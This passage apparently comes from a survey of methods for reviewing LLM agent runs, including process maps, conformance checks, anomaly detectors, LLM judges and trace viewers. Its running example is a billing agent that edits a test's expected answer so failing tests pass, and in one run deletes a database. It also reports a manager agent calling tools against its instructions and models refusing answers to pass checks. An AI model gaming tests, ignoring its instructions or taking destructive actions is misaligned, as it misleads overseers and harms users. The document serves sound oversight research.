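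Simplifying the picture makes rare events even harder to see. *Outflow* (Wongsuphasawat and Gotz, 2011) describes an early version of the Outflow tool, which lets users remove nodes and links that few patients share to make the main paths clearer. In the billing runs, filtering out paths with fewer than ten runs would remove only the deletion. These displays give more space to more common events, but one deleted database can matter more than 900 ordinary repairs.

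The most effective remedy is to filter by event type before merging. If the reviewer keeps only deletions and edits to tests, and drops the 979 runs that contain neither, the remaining 21 runs share the 800 pixels. The edits to tests get 762 pixels and the deletion gets 38. The filtered picture no longer shows what led to each event, but the reviewer can open those runs in full to find out. This filter has to come before any filter for rare paths. It also requires the reviewer to know which event types are dangerous, and it misses a database deletion if the agent used a general command line and the log labels the event "run command".

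A designer can also give rare branches a minimum size. Outflow, for example, adds a circle at the ends of paths so that even a small group remains visible. A minimum height of four pixels would make the deletion visible in the tree, but it would distort the picture if there were many rare branches. A hundred branches with one run each would take up 400 pixels, half the display, while containing only a tenth of the runs. The display should mark the enlarged branches and print the number of runs beside them.

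The third remedy is to list the outliers next to the picture. A list of rare sequences works for the billing runs, which follow only five paths. It would be useless for long runs, where almost every sequence is unique and would therefore be on the list. Listing rare event types is more practical. In the example, the list would begin with "delete database" (1 run), followed by "read specification" (19) and "edit test" (20). If 300 agents had deleted a database, the event would be far down the list, but its branch in the picture would be 240 pixels high.

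## Drawing process maps of many runs and marking deviations

LifeFlow's tree splits wherever two runs differ, so the same event type can appear on many branches. A process map has one node per event type, however many runs it covers, with arrows showing how the runs moved between nodes. The map stays small even when the runs are long, but it doesn't show the whole path of any single run.

Process maps come from process mining, which uses the records in an organisation's computer systems to find out how its work actually gets done. The starting point is an event log, a table in which each row is an event with a case, an activity and a time. van den Elzen, Jans and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-Faceted Visual Process Analytics*, use the example of expense reports, where each report is a case and "attach receipt" is an activity. For an agent, a case is a run and an activity is an event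 type. Process mining has three traditional tasks:

- Process discovery builds a model of the process from the log.
- Conformance checking compares the log with a model of how the process should go.
- Process enhancement adds information from the log to an existing model, such as where the delays occur.

A few variants usually account for most cases. In *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, van der Aalst (2019) says that fewer than 20% of variants typically cover more than 80% of cases. A model of the common variants is easy to draw, but he expects the remaining cases to cause most of the compliance problems. Similarly, two of the five variants in the 1,000 billing runs cover 960 runs, and all the test edits and the database deletion occurred in the other 40.

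### The example run as a graph

The usual process map is a directly-follows graph. For each pair of event types, the software counts how often the second immediately followed the first in the same run and prints that number on an arrow between them. According to van der Aalst, all of the more than 30 commercial process-mining products in 2019 started from such graphs.

The twelve steps of the example run contain eleven transitions:

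| Arrow | Count | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model call → edit file | 2 | 6 to 7, 9 to 10 |
| Edit file → run tests | 2 | 7 to 8, 10 to 11 |
| Run tests → model call | 2 | 8 to 9, 11 to 12 |
| Model call → read file | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Read file → model call | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Model call → run tests | 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Run tests → sub-agent search | 1 | 4 to 5 |
| Sub-agent search → model call | 1 | 5 to 6 |

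The three arrows with a count of 2 form a loop from model call to edit to test and back, which looks like ordinary debugging. The "edit file" node combines the attempted repair at step 7 with the tampering at step 10, so the tampering is no longer visible as a separate step. If the event type includes the file name, the node splits in two, and a separate arrow leads from the model call to "edit test_billing.py".

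Conversations are harder to divide into event types because an agent can phrase the same request in many ways. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives differently worded replies a common label, such as "request_confirmation", and draws one node per label. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups model calls that share a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. This works well for a system of specialised agents, but it would put all five of the billing agent's model calls in one node.

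### Paths that no run took

Suppose one run goes A-B-C and another goes D-B-E. Their graph looks like this:

```
A ---+         +---> C
     |         |
     +--> B ---+
     |         |
D ---+         +---> E
```

A reader can follow the arrows from A to B to E, although no run took that path. *Visually Representing History Dependencies in Event Logs* calls the cause a history dependency, meaning that what happens after B depends on what came before it. Van der Aalst lists "underfitting", where a model allows more behaviour than the log contains, among the limitations of these graphs.

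The graph of the 1,000 billing runs has seven nodes and nine arrows. Four of the arrows leave the node "tests fail":

| Next event after a failed test | Count |
|---|---|
| Edit program | 1,040 |
| Edit test | 20 |
| Read specification | 19 |
| Delete database | 1 |

Every agent that edited the test had first tried to repair the program, but a reader can follow the arrows from "read program" to "tests fail" to "edit test" and conclude that some had not. The graph also makes the tampering look rarer than it was. Edits to the test follow fewer than 2% of all failed tests but 25% of failed repairs, because all 20 edits happened in the 80 runs where the first repair had failed.

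Using separate event types for a first failure and a later failure would correct both mistakes. But someone has to know that the difference matters, and each split makes the graph larger.

If all its nodes are the same size, the graph gives the database deletion as much space as any other event, which is an advantage over LifeFlow's tree, where the deletion was less than a pixel high.

### What filtering does to the map

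Graphs of real processes often have so many arrows that analysts call them "spaghetti". Software therefore lets the user set thresholds. van der Aalst describes the full procedure:

1. Remove the runs whose variant is too rare.
2. Remove the event types that are too rare from the runs that are left.
3. Draw a node for each remaining event type.
4. Count the neighbouring pairs in the shortened runs, and draw an arrow for each pair that is common enough.

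He considers the first filter quite harmless, since the user knows that the map now covers only common variants. That is true for a manager who wants to see the ordinary process, but a reviewer looking for misconduct would lose the evidence, because a threshold of 50 runs removes every billing run in which the agent edited the test.

The second filter causes a less obvious problem, because most commercial products save time by hiding the rare nodes without recounting the pairs. The table shows what happens to the billing runs if the software removes event types with fewer than 50 events.

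| Arrow | All events | Filtered and recounted | Filtered without recounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail → edit program | 1,040 | 1,059 | 1,040 |
| Edit program → tests pass | 979 | 979 | 979 |
| Tests fail → edit test | 20 | Removed | Removed |
| Tests fail → tests pass | None | 20 | None |

The recounted map shows twenty tests going from failing to passing with nothing in between, so the filter must have hidden something. Without recounting, the only signs are totals that don't match. For example, the node "tests pass" has 999 events, but the arrows into it add up to 979.

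Times can be just as misleading. In van der Aalst's example, half of 1,000 cases go from A to B to C with a day between steps, and the other half go straight from A to C in ten days. If the user removes B, the correct map shows 1,000 cases going from A to C in an average of six days, while the shortcut shows only 500 cases and an average of ten days.

Even a correctly counted map can show loops where nothing was repeated. If two steps run in parallel, either can finish first, so the map has arrows in both directions between them. Van der Aalst simulated 10,000 cases of a process with only seven activities, some of them in parallel, and got 1,159 variants. He then set two commercial products, Disco and Celonis, to remove as many arrows as they allowed, and they drew different maps from the same log. Both reported an average of 1.5 days between two steps when the true average was 3.5, because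 they counted only the 2,530 cases in which one step came directly after the other. Current versions of these products may behave differently. Three other discovery methods, which use notations that can represent parallel steps, recovered the original process.

Users also get little help in choosing a threshold. In *Interactivity*, Zerbato, Hadar and colleagues describe an analyst who tries keeping 75%, then 85%, then 90% of cases. The software offers no preview, and each new map replaces the last, so the analyst has to compare them from screenshots or memory.

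### Adding a timeline

Montana, Resinas and Villa-Uriol (2026), in *Addressing Directly-Follows Graphs limitations with visualization of event sequences*, pair the graph with a timeline from Sequen-C. They use records of 150,370 traffic fines in Italy to illustrate four problems.

| Problem | Directly-follows graph | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| General structure | Dense arrows hide the main paths | Taller bars mark the common sequences |
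| Parallel events | "Add penalty" follows many unrelated events | Aligning the sequences shows that its position varies |
| False paths | Arrows run both ways between payment and penalty | Cases contain several payments but only one penalty |
| Repetition | An arrow from "payment" to itself gives no number of repeats per case | Each payment appears separately |

The timeline also shows complete routes to an event. Fines that went to a debt collector had usually passed through notification and a penalty, whereas fines that people paid immediately ended before those steps. But Montana and colleagues don't recommend dropping the graph, because a timeline that scales its bars by frequency can hide a rare but important event.

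Another option is to arrange the graph itself along a time axis, as *Timeline-based Process Discovery* (2024) does. The process then visibly starts at one end and finishes at the other, although some arrows seem to run backwards in time.

A later paper, Montana, Resinas and Villa-Uriol's *Interactive Strategies for Coordinated Exploration of Timeline and Directly-Follows Graph Visualizations* (2026), connects the two displays in four ways:

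- Pointing at a variant on the timeline highlights its path in the graph.
- Pulling a node out of the graph makes the software recalculate the arrows without it.
- Selecting an arrow shows which variants contain that transition, and where.
- Selecting a node lets the user trace what came before or after it, one step at a time.

Pulling out a node would be particularly useful for agent runs, because the model call links almost all the other steps. In the example run, it is part of eight of the eleven transitions. With that node pulled out, the graph shows which actions followed each other. Selecting the arrow into "edit test" would then show the 20 runs that contain it, along with the failed repairs that came first. Montana and colleagues have not yet tested the design with analysts or examined how well it handles large logs.

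### How well people read process maps

In *A Comparative User Study on Control-Flow Visualizations of Event Log Data*, van der Linden, Willemsen and colleagues tested seven displays on 48 participants. The displays were directly-follows graphs, variant timelines, Sankey diagrams, icicle plots (trees drawn as adjoining blocks) and three formal process-modelling notations. Only the directly-follows graph, the variant timeline and the Sankey diagram significantly outperformed other displays on the chosen tasks. The directly-follows graph beat most of the others for finding the most frequent activity. It also did well for finding loops of three events, a task participants found hard.

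Participants nevertheless did not prefer the graph, especially if they didn't understand it. A team that chose a display by asking reviewers which one they liked could therefore end up with a less accurate one. The results are less informative about finding misconduct, because a map with numbered nodes makes the most frequent activity easiest to see, and a reviewer often needs to find the rarest.

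### Comparing runs with a procedure

A map shows what agents did, but a reviewer also needs to know what they were supposed to do. In conformance checking, someone writes down the intended process, and software compares each run with it. Suppose the billing agent should read the program, run the tests, and then alternate between editing the program and running the tests until they pass. One common method, called alignment, finds a permitted sequence closest to the actual run, much as edit distance compares two runs. In the example run, it would mark the documentation search as an extra step, and it would also mark the edit to the test, since the procedure calls for another edit to the program at that point.

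Of the 1,000 billing runs, 960 follow this procedure. The other 40 include the 20 edits to tests, the deletion, and 19 runs in which the agent harmlessly read the specification. A reviewer could instead list what agents must not do. A rule against editing tests flags exactly the 20 runs with such an edit, but misses the deletion because nobody thought to forbid it. A cautious reviewer would use both lists, because a list of permitted steps produces more false alarms and a list of forbidden steps misses more problems that nobody anticipated.

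The procedure must come from the task's instructions or from an expert. If software derives it from the same 1,000 runs, the procedure will include editing the test, and the tampering won't count as a deviation.

In *Visualizations for Conformance Checking Tasks*, Häge, Kriecherbauer and Grohs examined how nine process-mining tools display conformance-checking results and asked 20 people to rank the options. For locating deviations, participants slightly preferred a simple flow chart with a table over a full process diagram, and ranked a table alone last. For showing how often each violation occurred, they preferred bar charts, though more of the tools used tables. Thirteen of the 20 were students, and the study measured participants' preferences, not how accurately they found deviations. The preference for a chart with a table makes sense for agent review, since the chart can show where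 a deviation occurred and the table can list the runs to open.

### Process maps of agents

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same formula. One agent broke expressions into steps, another calculated, and a manager had instructions to delegate the work and never call the tools itself. In most runs, the manager called them anyway. The map showed this because each event type combined the agent's name with the tool's name. With only the tool's name, a multiplication by the manager would have been in the same node as one by the calculator.

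A second map showed a rare path to the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula had none. In the logs, the model had added them itself. Fournier and colleagues also give a formula for the number of runs *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing a path at least once: (1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05, where *p* is the share of runs that take the path. A path taken in 1% of runs requires 299 runs, and one taken in 0.1% requires 2,995. A map of 290 runs would therefore probably miss misconduct that happens once in a thousand runs.

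Graphectory is a graph designed for coding agents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, give each distinct action its own node, identified by the type of action and its arguments. The two edits in the example run would therefore be separate nodes, while the three identical test commands would share one. The software also assigns each action to a phase of the work: localization (finding the bug), patching (changing the program), validation (checking the change) or "general" for anything else. The phase can depend on whether the agent has already changed the program:

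| Action | Before the first change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a program file | Localization | Localization |
| Edit a program file | Patching | Patching |
| Edit a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Run tests | Localization | Validation |

These rules label the tampering at step 10 as validation. That label suits an agent that writes a new test to check its repair, but the rules also apply it to changing the expected answer in an existing test. The summary of phases merges neighbouring steps of the same kind, so the example run becomes "localization, patching, validation". The sound run, in which the agent went back to the program and repaired it properly, goes through all three phases twice. Liu and colleagues found that successful runs often had the tidy three-phase pattern and that unsuccessful ones were more repetitive, so on this measure the run with the tampering looks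 better than the sound one. A separate label for changes to existing tests would prevent this.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the graph into an interactive display. Colours mark the phases, and clicking a node shows the agent's reasoning, action and result, with a tab for each time the action occurred. A panel shows which files the agent viewed and edited, and when, so a reviewer could spot the change to test_billing.py. A Sankey diagram summarises the phases of many runs.

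The collection behind the tool contains 3,973 runs by two coding agents with four different models. A run's log averages 35,664 lines, while its graph averages about 35 nodes and 50 arrows. Merging repeated actions makes the graphs only about 15% smaller. Most of the reduction comes from moving the text behind the nodes, and the reviewer still has to read that text to learn what an edit changed.

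Five people tested the viewer against a command-line program that displays the log as text. With each tool, they had ten minutes to find runs with each of five features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a result longer than 20,000 characters. They gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with the text program and 21 with the viewer.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates the viewer's value. Everyone used the text first, so they had practised the tasks before they saw the graph. As Jyu and colleagues acknowledge, the tasks also suited visual search. A short script could have found most of these features without a display, and none of the questions was about whether the agent had done something wrong.

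### State machines built from runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns a directly-follows graph into a finite-state machine, a model that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. The method builds a prefix tree of the runs and merges all nodes that have the same latest event, which leaves one state per event type plus a starting state. Across twelve collections of agent runs, the machines had only 7 to 43 states, and each took a fraction of a second to build.

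In the last step, the software drops any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only transition out of its state. For the billing runs, this would remove the arrow from "tests fail" to "delete database", leaving the "delete database" state on the map with no arrow leading to it.

The machine can replay a new run and measure its "replay fitness", the share of the run's events it replays before reaching a transition that the machine doesn't have. Replay fitness predicted which runs would fail no better than guessing. The software builds each machine from both failed and successful runs, and new runs replayed almost completely, with an average fitness of at least 0.997 in every collection. The example run's tampering would also replay perfectly on a machine built from the 1,000 billing runs, since 20 agents had done the same thing.

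Cho and colleagues' predictions improved greatly when they used more detail, such as how often a run visited each state and how improbable its transitions were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best result was 0.94, and they scored 0.89 on a collection of runs labelled as safe or unsafe. These scores apply to whole runs, and detectors that score single steps are a separate method. A person looking at the map should therefore know that a run can fail even if every move it makes appears there.

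The maps may also reflect the tools more than the model. In a set of customer-service tasks, a state machine built from the runs of four models replayed each model's runs perfectly. A reviewer who replaces one model with another should therefore compare how often each transition occurs, because the map's shape may hardly change.

### Checking rules about order

A written rule can express conditions that a map can't, such as "do not edit a test until the user has approved it". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. For example, G(search → F cite), where G means "always" and F means "eventually", requires that every search eventually be followed by a citation. Rules can also refer to a tool's arguments or results, count calls, or require that every file name in an answer appeared in some tool's output.

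Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the total weight of the unbroken rules divided by the total weight of all the rules. Suppose the billing agent has three rules: read the program before editing it, run the tests before reporting, and do not edit tests without approval. The example run breaks only the last. With equal weights it scores 0.67, but if that rule has a weight of 8 and the others 1 each, it scores 0.2. Because the score depends so much on the chosen weights, a display should name the broken rule and link to the step that broke it.

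The software can check a run after it finishes or check each tool call before it happens. Checking calls in advance could have blocked step 10 in the billing run. But it can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, because that rule isn't broken until the run ends without it.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with prescribed sequences of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.87 against 0.74, but was right only 43% of the time. Getting the right answer and following the procedure are therefore only weak evidence of each other. The tools only did arithmetic, so the gap may be larger or smaller in real work.

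Someone who knows the work has to write the rules, and an agent can satisfy a rule without doing what the rule's author wanted. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers passed the check for unsupported names, mostly because the models refused to answer and so named nothing. An agent that writes the test's expected answer into the billing program, as in run E, can satisfy all three rules.

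## Spotting an unusual step by eye and with automatic flags

Reviewers also have to notice problems that no written rule covers. They can look for unusual steps in a display, or let software flag suspicious ones for them to read.

### Which anomalies a display can show

A step stands out in a display if its type, timing or position differs from the rest. If only its content is wrong, it looks like any other step until someone opens it.

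| Anomaly | What the reviewer sees | Does step 10 of the example run have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare event type | A label or colour that seldom occurs | Only if edits to test files have their own type |
| Odd duration | A bar much longer or shorter than usual for that operation | No, edits normally take about a second |
| Missing step | A gap where comparable runs have an event | Only if the display expects the user's approval before the edit |
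| Wrong order | Two events in reverse order when runs are lined up | No, agents often edit a file after a failed test |
| Loop | The same few events many times over | No, the agent edits and retests only twice |
| Wrong content | Nothing | Yes |

Step 10 is therefore an ordinary event with the wrong content. Including the file name in the event type makes the step rare, but only in comparison with other runs. In the example run, reading the program, searching the documentation, editing the program and editing the test each happen once, so a display that highlighted rare events would mark three harmless steps along with the tampering. Only 20 of the 1,000 billing runs contain an edit to the test.

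Even then, the reviewer has to read the edit to judge it, because the edit that the user approved in run D has the same type. Run E, in which the agent wrote the expected answer into the program, has no visible anomaly because the event is an edit to billing.py that takes the usual time and comes at the usual point.

### Comparing an unusual sequence with normal ones

*Visual Anomaly Detection in Event Sequence Data* (Guo, Gotz and colleagues, 2019) combines a neural network that detects anomalies with a display that helps people check its results. The network compresses each sequence into 16 numbers and then reconstructs the sequence from them. Because it learns from mostly normal sequences, the reconstruction shows roughly what should have happened, with a probability for each event at each point.

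The software then looks for two kinds of anomaly. A "missing" event is one that the reconstruction predicts but the sequence lacks, and its score is its predicted probability. A "redundant" event is one that the sequence contains but the reconstruction doesn't predict, and its score is 1 minus its predicted probability. By default, the software flags events that score above 0.6.

Suppose the probabilities matched the frequencies in the billing runs, where 75% of agents edited the program again after a failed first repair and 25% tampered with the test. In a run with tampering, the software would flag the second repair as a missing event and the edit to the test as a redundant event, each with a score of 0.75. If half the agents had tampered, both scores would be 0.5 and the software would flag neither.

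The display puts the unusual sequence at the top and similar normal ones at the bottom. A circle between them marks each suspicious event. The circle's size shows the event's score, its colour shows whether the event is missing or redundant, and the colour's strength shows how many of the normal sequences support the finding.

The detector outperformed two older methods on records of system calls from normal and hacked computers. The evidence for the display is a case study in which four cardiologists examined one of 404 unusual patients from a group of 10,183. They compared him with 105 similar patients and noticed that only he had received phenobarbital, which one cardiologist called a rare choice for a man of 69. They also noticed an important heart test with a score of 0.59, just below the default threshold. Guo and colleagues did not measure how accurately or quickly the cardiologists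 worked, or compare the display with another one.

Displays for computer logs use similar designs. The *Survey on Visual Analysis of Event Sequence Data* describes one that draws each log event as a coloured rectangle, so that a user can see which events made a suspicious log unusual. The controlled studies of ShiViz and CyberForensic TimeLab also involved logs, but neither tested how well people notice unexpected events.

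### An experiment with execution traces

Programmers used traces to understand ordinary software long before language-model agents existed. In *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization*, Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen reviewed 21 trace displays published between 1988 and 2008 and found that researchers had evaluated them almost entirely through case studies. They then tested their own tool, Extravis, on 34 people, mostly doctoral and master's students.

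Extravis has two linked views. One shows the whole trace as a very large sequence diagram, and the other arranges the program's parts in a circle and draws bundles of lines between those that call each other. The participants had 90 minutes to answer questions about Checkstyle, a tool that checks code style. All of them used Eclipse, a standard programming environment, and half also had Extravis and two traces of 31,260 and 17,126 calls.

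| First six tasks | Eclipse | Eclipse with Extravis |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 77 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Average score out of 24 | 12.5 | 17.9 |

Both differences were statistically significant. But the Eclipse group had no traces, so the benefit may have come from the extra data as well as from the display. Cornelissen and colleagues left the last two tasks out of the totals because several participants had not finished them.

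One of those tasks asked how Checkstyle handles warnings and gave no clear place to start. The Eclipse group was faster and scored slightly higher, with 3.1 points out of 4 to the Extravis group's 2.8. Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that the Extravis users didn't know what to look for in the trace. Someone reviewing an agent's run without a particular suspicion is in much the same position.

None of the tasks was to find something wrong. *Comparing Trace Visualizations* (Fittkau, Finke and colleagues, 2015) used similar tasks to compare Extravis with another tool, so it also tested how well people understood a program. These experiments are good evidence that a display can help people answer a specific question about a trace, but only weak evidence that it helps them spot an anomaly.

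### Missing what is rare

Research on visual search suggests that people will miss some anomalies even when a display shows them. In a typical experiment, participants say whether each image in a series contains a target. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, participants missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

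Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in a separate session where half the cases had cancer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. This shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind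 wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment with 60 people.

The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, not traces or logs. The effect could be smaller for someone reviewing an agent run, because the shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and a reviewer seldom gets such feedback. It could also be larger, because the shift grew as targets became rarer. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, whereas two bad steps in a run of 500 are only 0.4% of the steps.

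The problem is also hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms.

### Why most flags can be false

Software doesn't get bored, but rare targets cause a different problem for it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a run of 500 steps with two bad ones, it produces on average:

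- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct flags;
- 498 × 0.05 = 24.9 false flags.

The reviewer gets about 27 flags, of which fewer than two are correct, so a given flag has a 7% chance of being correct. The flags are still useful, because reading 27 steps takes much less time than reading 500, and a flagged step is about 17 times as likely to be bad as a step chosen at random. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.36% of good steps.

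A larger share of the flags are false if most runs are clean. Suppose ten of 1,000 such runs contain two bad steps each. The detector then raises about 25,000 false flags and 18 correct ones. At one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 417 hours to check them. A team could instead rank the flags and read only the top ones, or combine them into one score per run.

### Detectors that learn from successful runs

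*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes OAT, a detector that learns how successful agent runs usually progress and flags steps that depart from that pattern. This avoids the cost of having experts label each step, but the training data contains no failures.

Such a detector can learn to treat tampering as normal, because all 20 billing runs with an edited test ended in a pass. A procedure derived from the runs has the same problem.

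### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads the text of a run and names the faulty steps, so it can catch wrong content that a display doesn't show. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such judges, built from 148 traces of agents doing web research or fixing software. Four experts labelled 841 errors, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces for correctly naming both the location and the type of an error. The coding traces were too long for three of the models to process.

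Automatic flags are much more accurate when a model judges the trace in smaller parts. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and added some scores for the whole run. Of the spans this system flagged, 82% matched a labelled error on the research traces and 86% did on the coding traces. When the same model read each trace in one go, the figures were 29% and 7%. The system comes from Deepchecks, where Madvil and colleagues work, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation.

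These percentages don't count the errors that the system failed to flag, and they would be much lower if errors were rare. Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans. The detector whose flags were correct 7% of the time in the 500-step run would be correct 88% of the time on TRAIL, because errors are more common there.

The labels are also uncertain. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the model repeatedly gave a tool invalid arguments, and the experts sometimes marked the model call as the error and sometimes the tool call. In the example run, a judge could reasonably flag either step 9, where the model chose to edit the test, or step 10, where the edit happened. A test that accepts only one step would count a flag on the other as a mistake, even though that flag would lead a reviewer to the right place.

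A judge's score means little unless it is compared with a simple guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on TRAIL, always naming the middle step was right for 10% of the research traces and 3% of the coding traces. A judge using GPT-4o, now an old model, never named the exact step. *RecordRoute* (2026) presents a newer detector that found the exact step 82% of the time on kinds of tasks absent from its training. When the agents ran on unfamiliar software, the detector was right 49.0% of the time, while always naming the last step was right 49.4% of the time. A team should therefore test a detector on its own agents before relying on it.

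A flag near the error may be good enough for a human reviewer. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the exact step that caused a failure in 46% of one set of runs and 29% of another, while *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports coming within five steps of the critical error 73% of the time. A window of five steps on either side of a flag contains at most 11 steps, which is a small part of a 500-step run. In the twelve-step example run, the same window around step 10 would cover eight steps.

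Judges that explain failures are of little help if nobody knows the run went wrong. The example run ended with a passing test, so it would never reach them. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts check 2,790 research-agent runs and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones.

They also built DRIFT, a judge that lists each claim an agent makes and the later steps that rely on it, checks whether anything in the run supports the claim, and flags the steps where an unsupported claim affects the answer. In the example run, such a judge could flag the claim that the bug is fixed, which rests on the altered test.

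Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on 1,000 runs, divided into easy and hard ones. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT found 67% of the faulty spans in the easy runs and 41% in the hard ones. The same model found 22% and 13% when it read the whole run without DRIFT. About two-thirds of DRIFT's flags were correct, but it identified the first error in only 24% of runs. More recent models may do better. Every run in the test contained an error, so the results do not show how many false flags DRIFT would raise in clean runs.

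### Searching a whole collection

If a reviewer knows what kind of behaviour to look for, a judge can search every run for it. The research lab Transluce built a tool for this called Docent, which Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, present as a way to find broken tasks and unexpected behaviour in minutes. The work has three main parts:

1. The user describes a behaviour, such as cheating. Transluce recommends refining a vague description into a detailed procedure that a language model can apply consistently.
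2. A model reads each transcript separately and answers the question. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of asking whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why.
3. Another step groups the answers, for instance by cause. The resulting report cites the runs behind each claim, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*.

For the billing runs, a reviewer could ask the model whether the agent changed the expected value in an existing test, and whether the user had allowed it. The model reads each run separately, so a rare case doesn't shrink to a fraction of a pixel as it does in LifeFlow's tree. However, the model wouldn't find the deleted database by answering this question, and a broader one such as "Did the agent do anything harmful?" leaves more to its interpretation.

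Judging whole runs also makes each flag more likely to be right. If the model catches 90% of the 20 runs with tampering and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it produces 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. The reviewer can dismiss the false ones by opening the cited runs, but the report doesn't help them find the two runs the model missed. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag.

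The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses similar tools. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* mentions using them to find and correct cases of cheating in its own agent tests.

### What flags do to the rest of the search

The best evidence about how flags affect attention comes from medicine, where software marks the areas of a mammogram that are likely to contain cancer. Earlier research found that correct marks improved people's searches and incorrect ones made them worse. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared ways of presenting the marks. People missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to see them.

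*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* likewise warns that people can rely too heavily on marks, particularly when the marks appear from the start. Telling people how accurate the software is may not solve this, since *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports that doing so made their decisions worse.

These experiments used images, so they can't show how large the effect would be in a trace. But there is still reason for caution. In the 500-step run, the detector leaves about 473 steps unflagged, containing 0.2 bad steps on average. Bad steps are therefore almost ten times rarer among the steps the reviewer still has to search than in the whole run. If the detector's misses are independent, there is a 19% chance that it has missed at least one of the two bad steps.

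A trace viewer could follow Kunar's procedure by hiding the flags until the reviewer has looked through the run. This is practical for a run of twelve steps but not for one of 500. In a long run, the reviewer could first check the file changes and outside connections without flags, then turn the flags on for everything else.

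## Choosing a display for language-model agent runs

Most of the displays so far come from work on patients, websites and servers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built prototypes for language-model systems. Some show every action, some show a model's summary of the actions, and one shows the options the agent rejected.

### Every action in one branching picture

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, an addition to the coding agent OpenCode. It divides a task into cards, one for each subtask or sub-agent. Each card contains a graph of the agent's actions, from the request to the outcome. A node has an icon for the type of action, and is larger if the action took longer, more opaque if it used more tokens, and red if it failed. Pointing at a node shows the action's parameters and output.

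Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with OpenCode's ordinary log. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Participants got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7. Both differences were statistically significant. But participants knew from each question what to look for in a short excerpt, so the test doesn't show whether they would have found an error in a run of several hours.

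The picture would also make the tampering in the billing run hard to see. The edit to the test took one second and used few tokens, so its node would be among the smallest and faintest. It would not be red, because the edit succeeded, and it would have the same icon as the legitimate edit to billing.py. VibeTrace can filter nodes by duration or token use, but filtering for long or token-heavy steps would hide the edit. For this kind of review, it would work better to make all the nodes the same size and use opacity to show which files the agent had permission to change.

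In one of the paper's case studies, a user saw three red nodes in a run that was supposed to produce a web page. One marked a search that had hit a usage limit, which was harmless because later searches worked. The other two marked failed attempts to save the agent's work. The red nodes showed the user where to look, but not why the saves had failed. The user learned that by opening the last node, where the agent had written in its closing summary that it had no tool for writing files.

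### Several views of the same record

*AgentGUI* presents an interface with four views of a run. An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and results, and an overview shows how long each part of the work took. A debug log lists the model calls with their token counts, and a console shows the commands. Another tab previews the files the agent produced.

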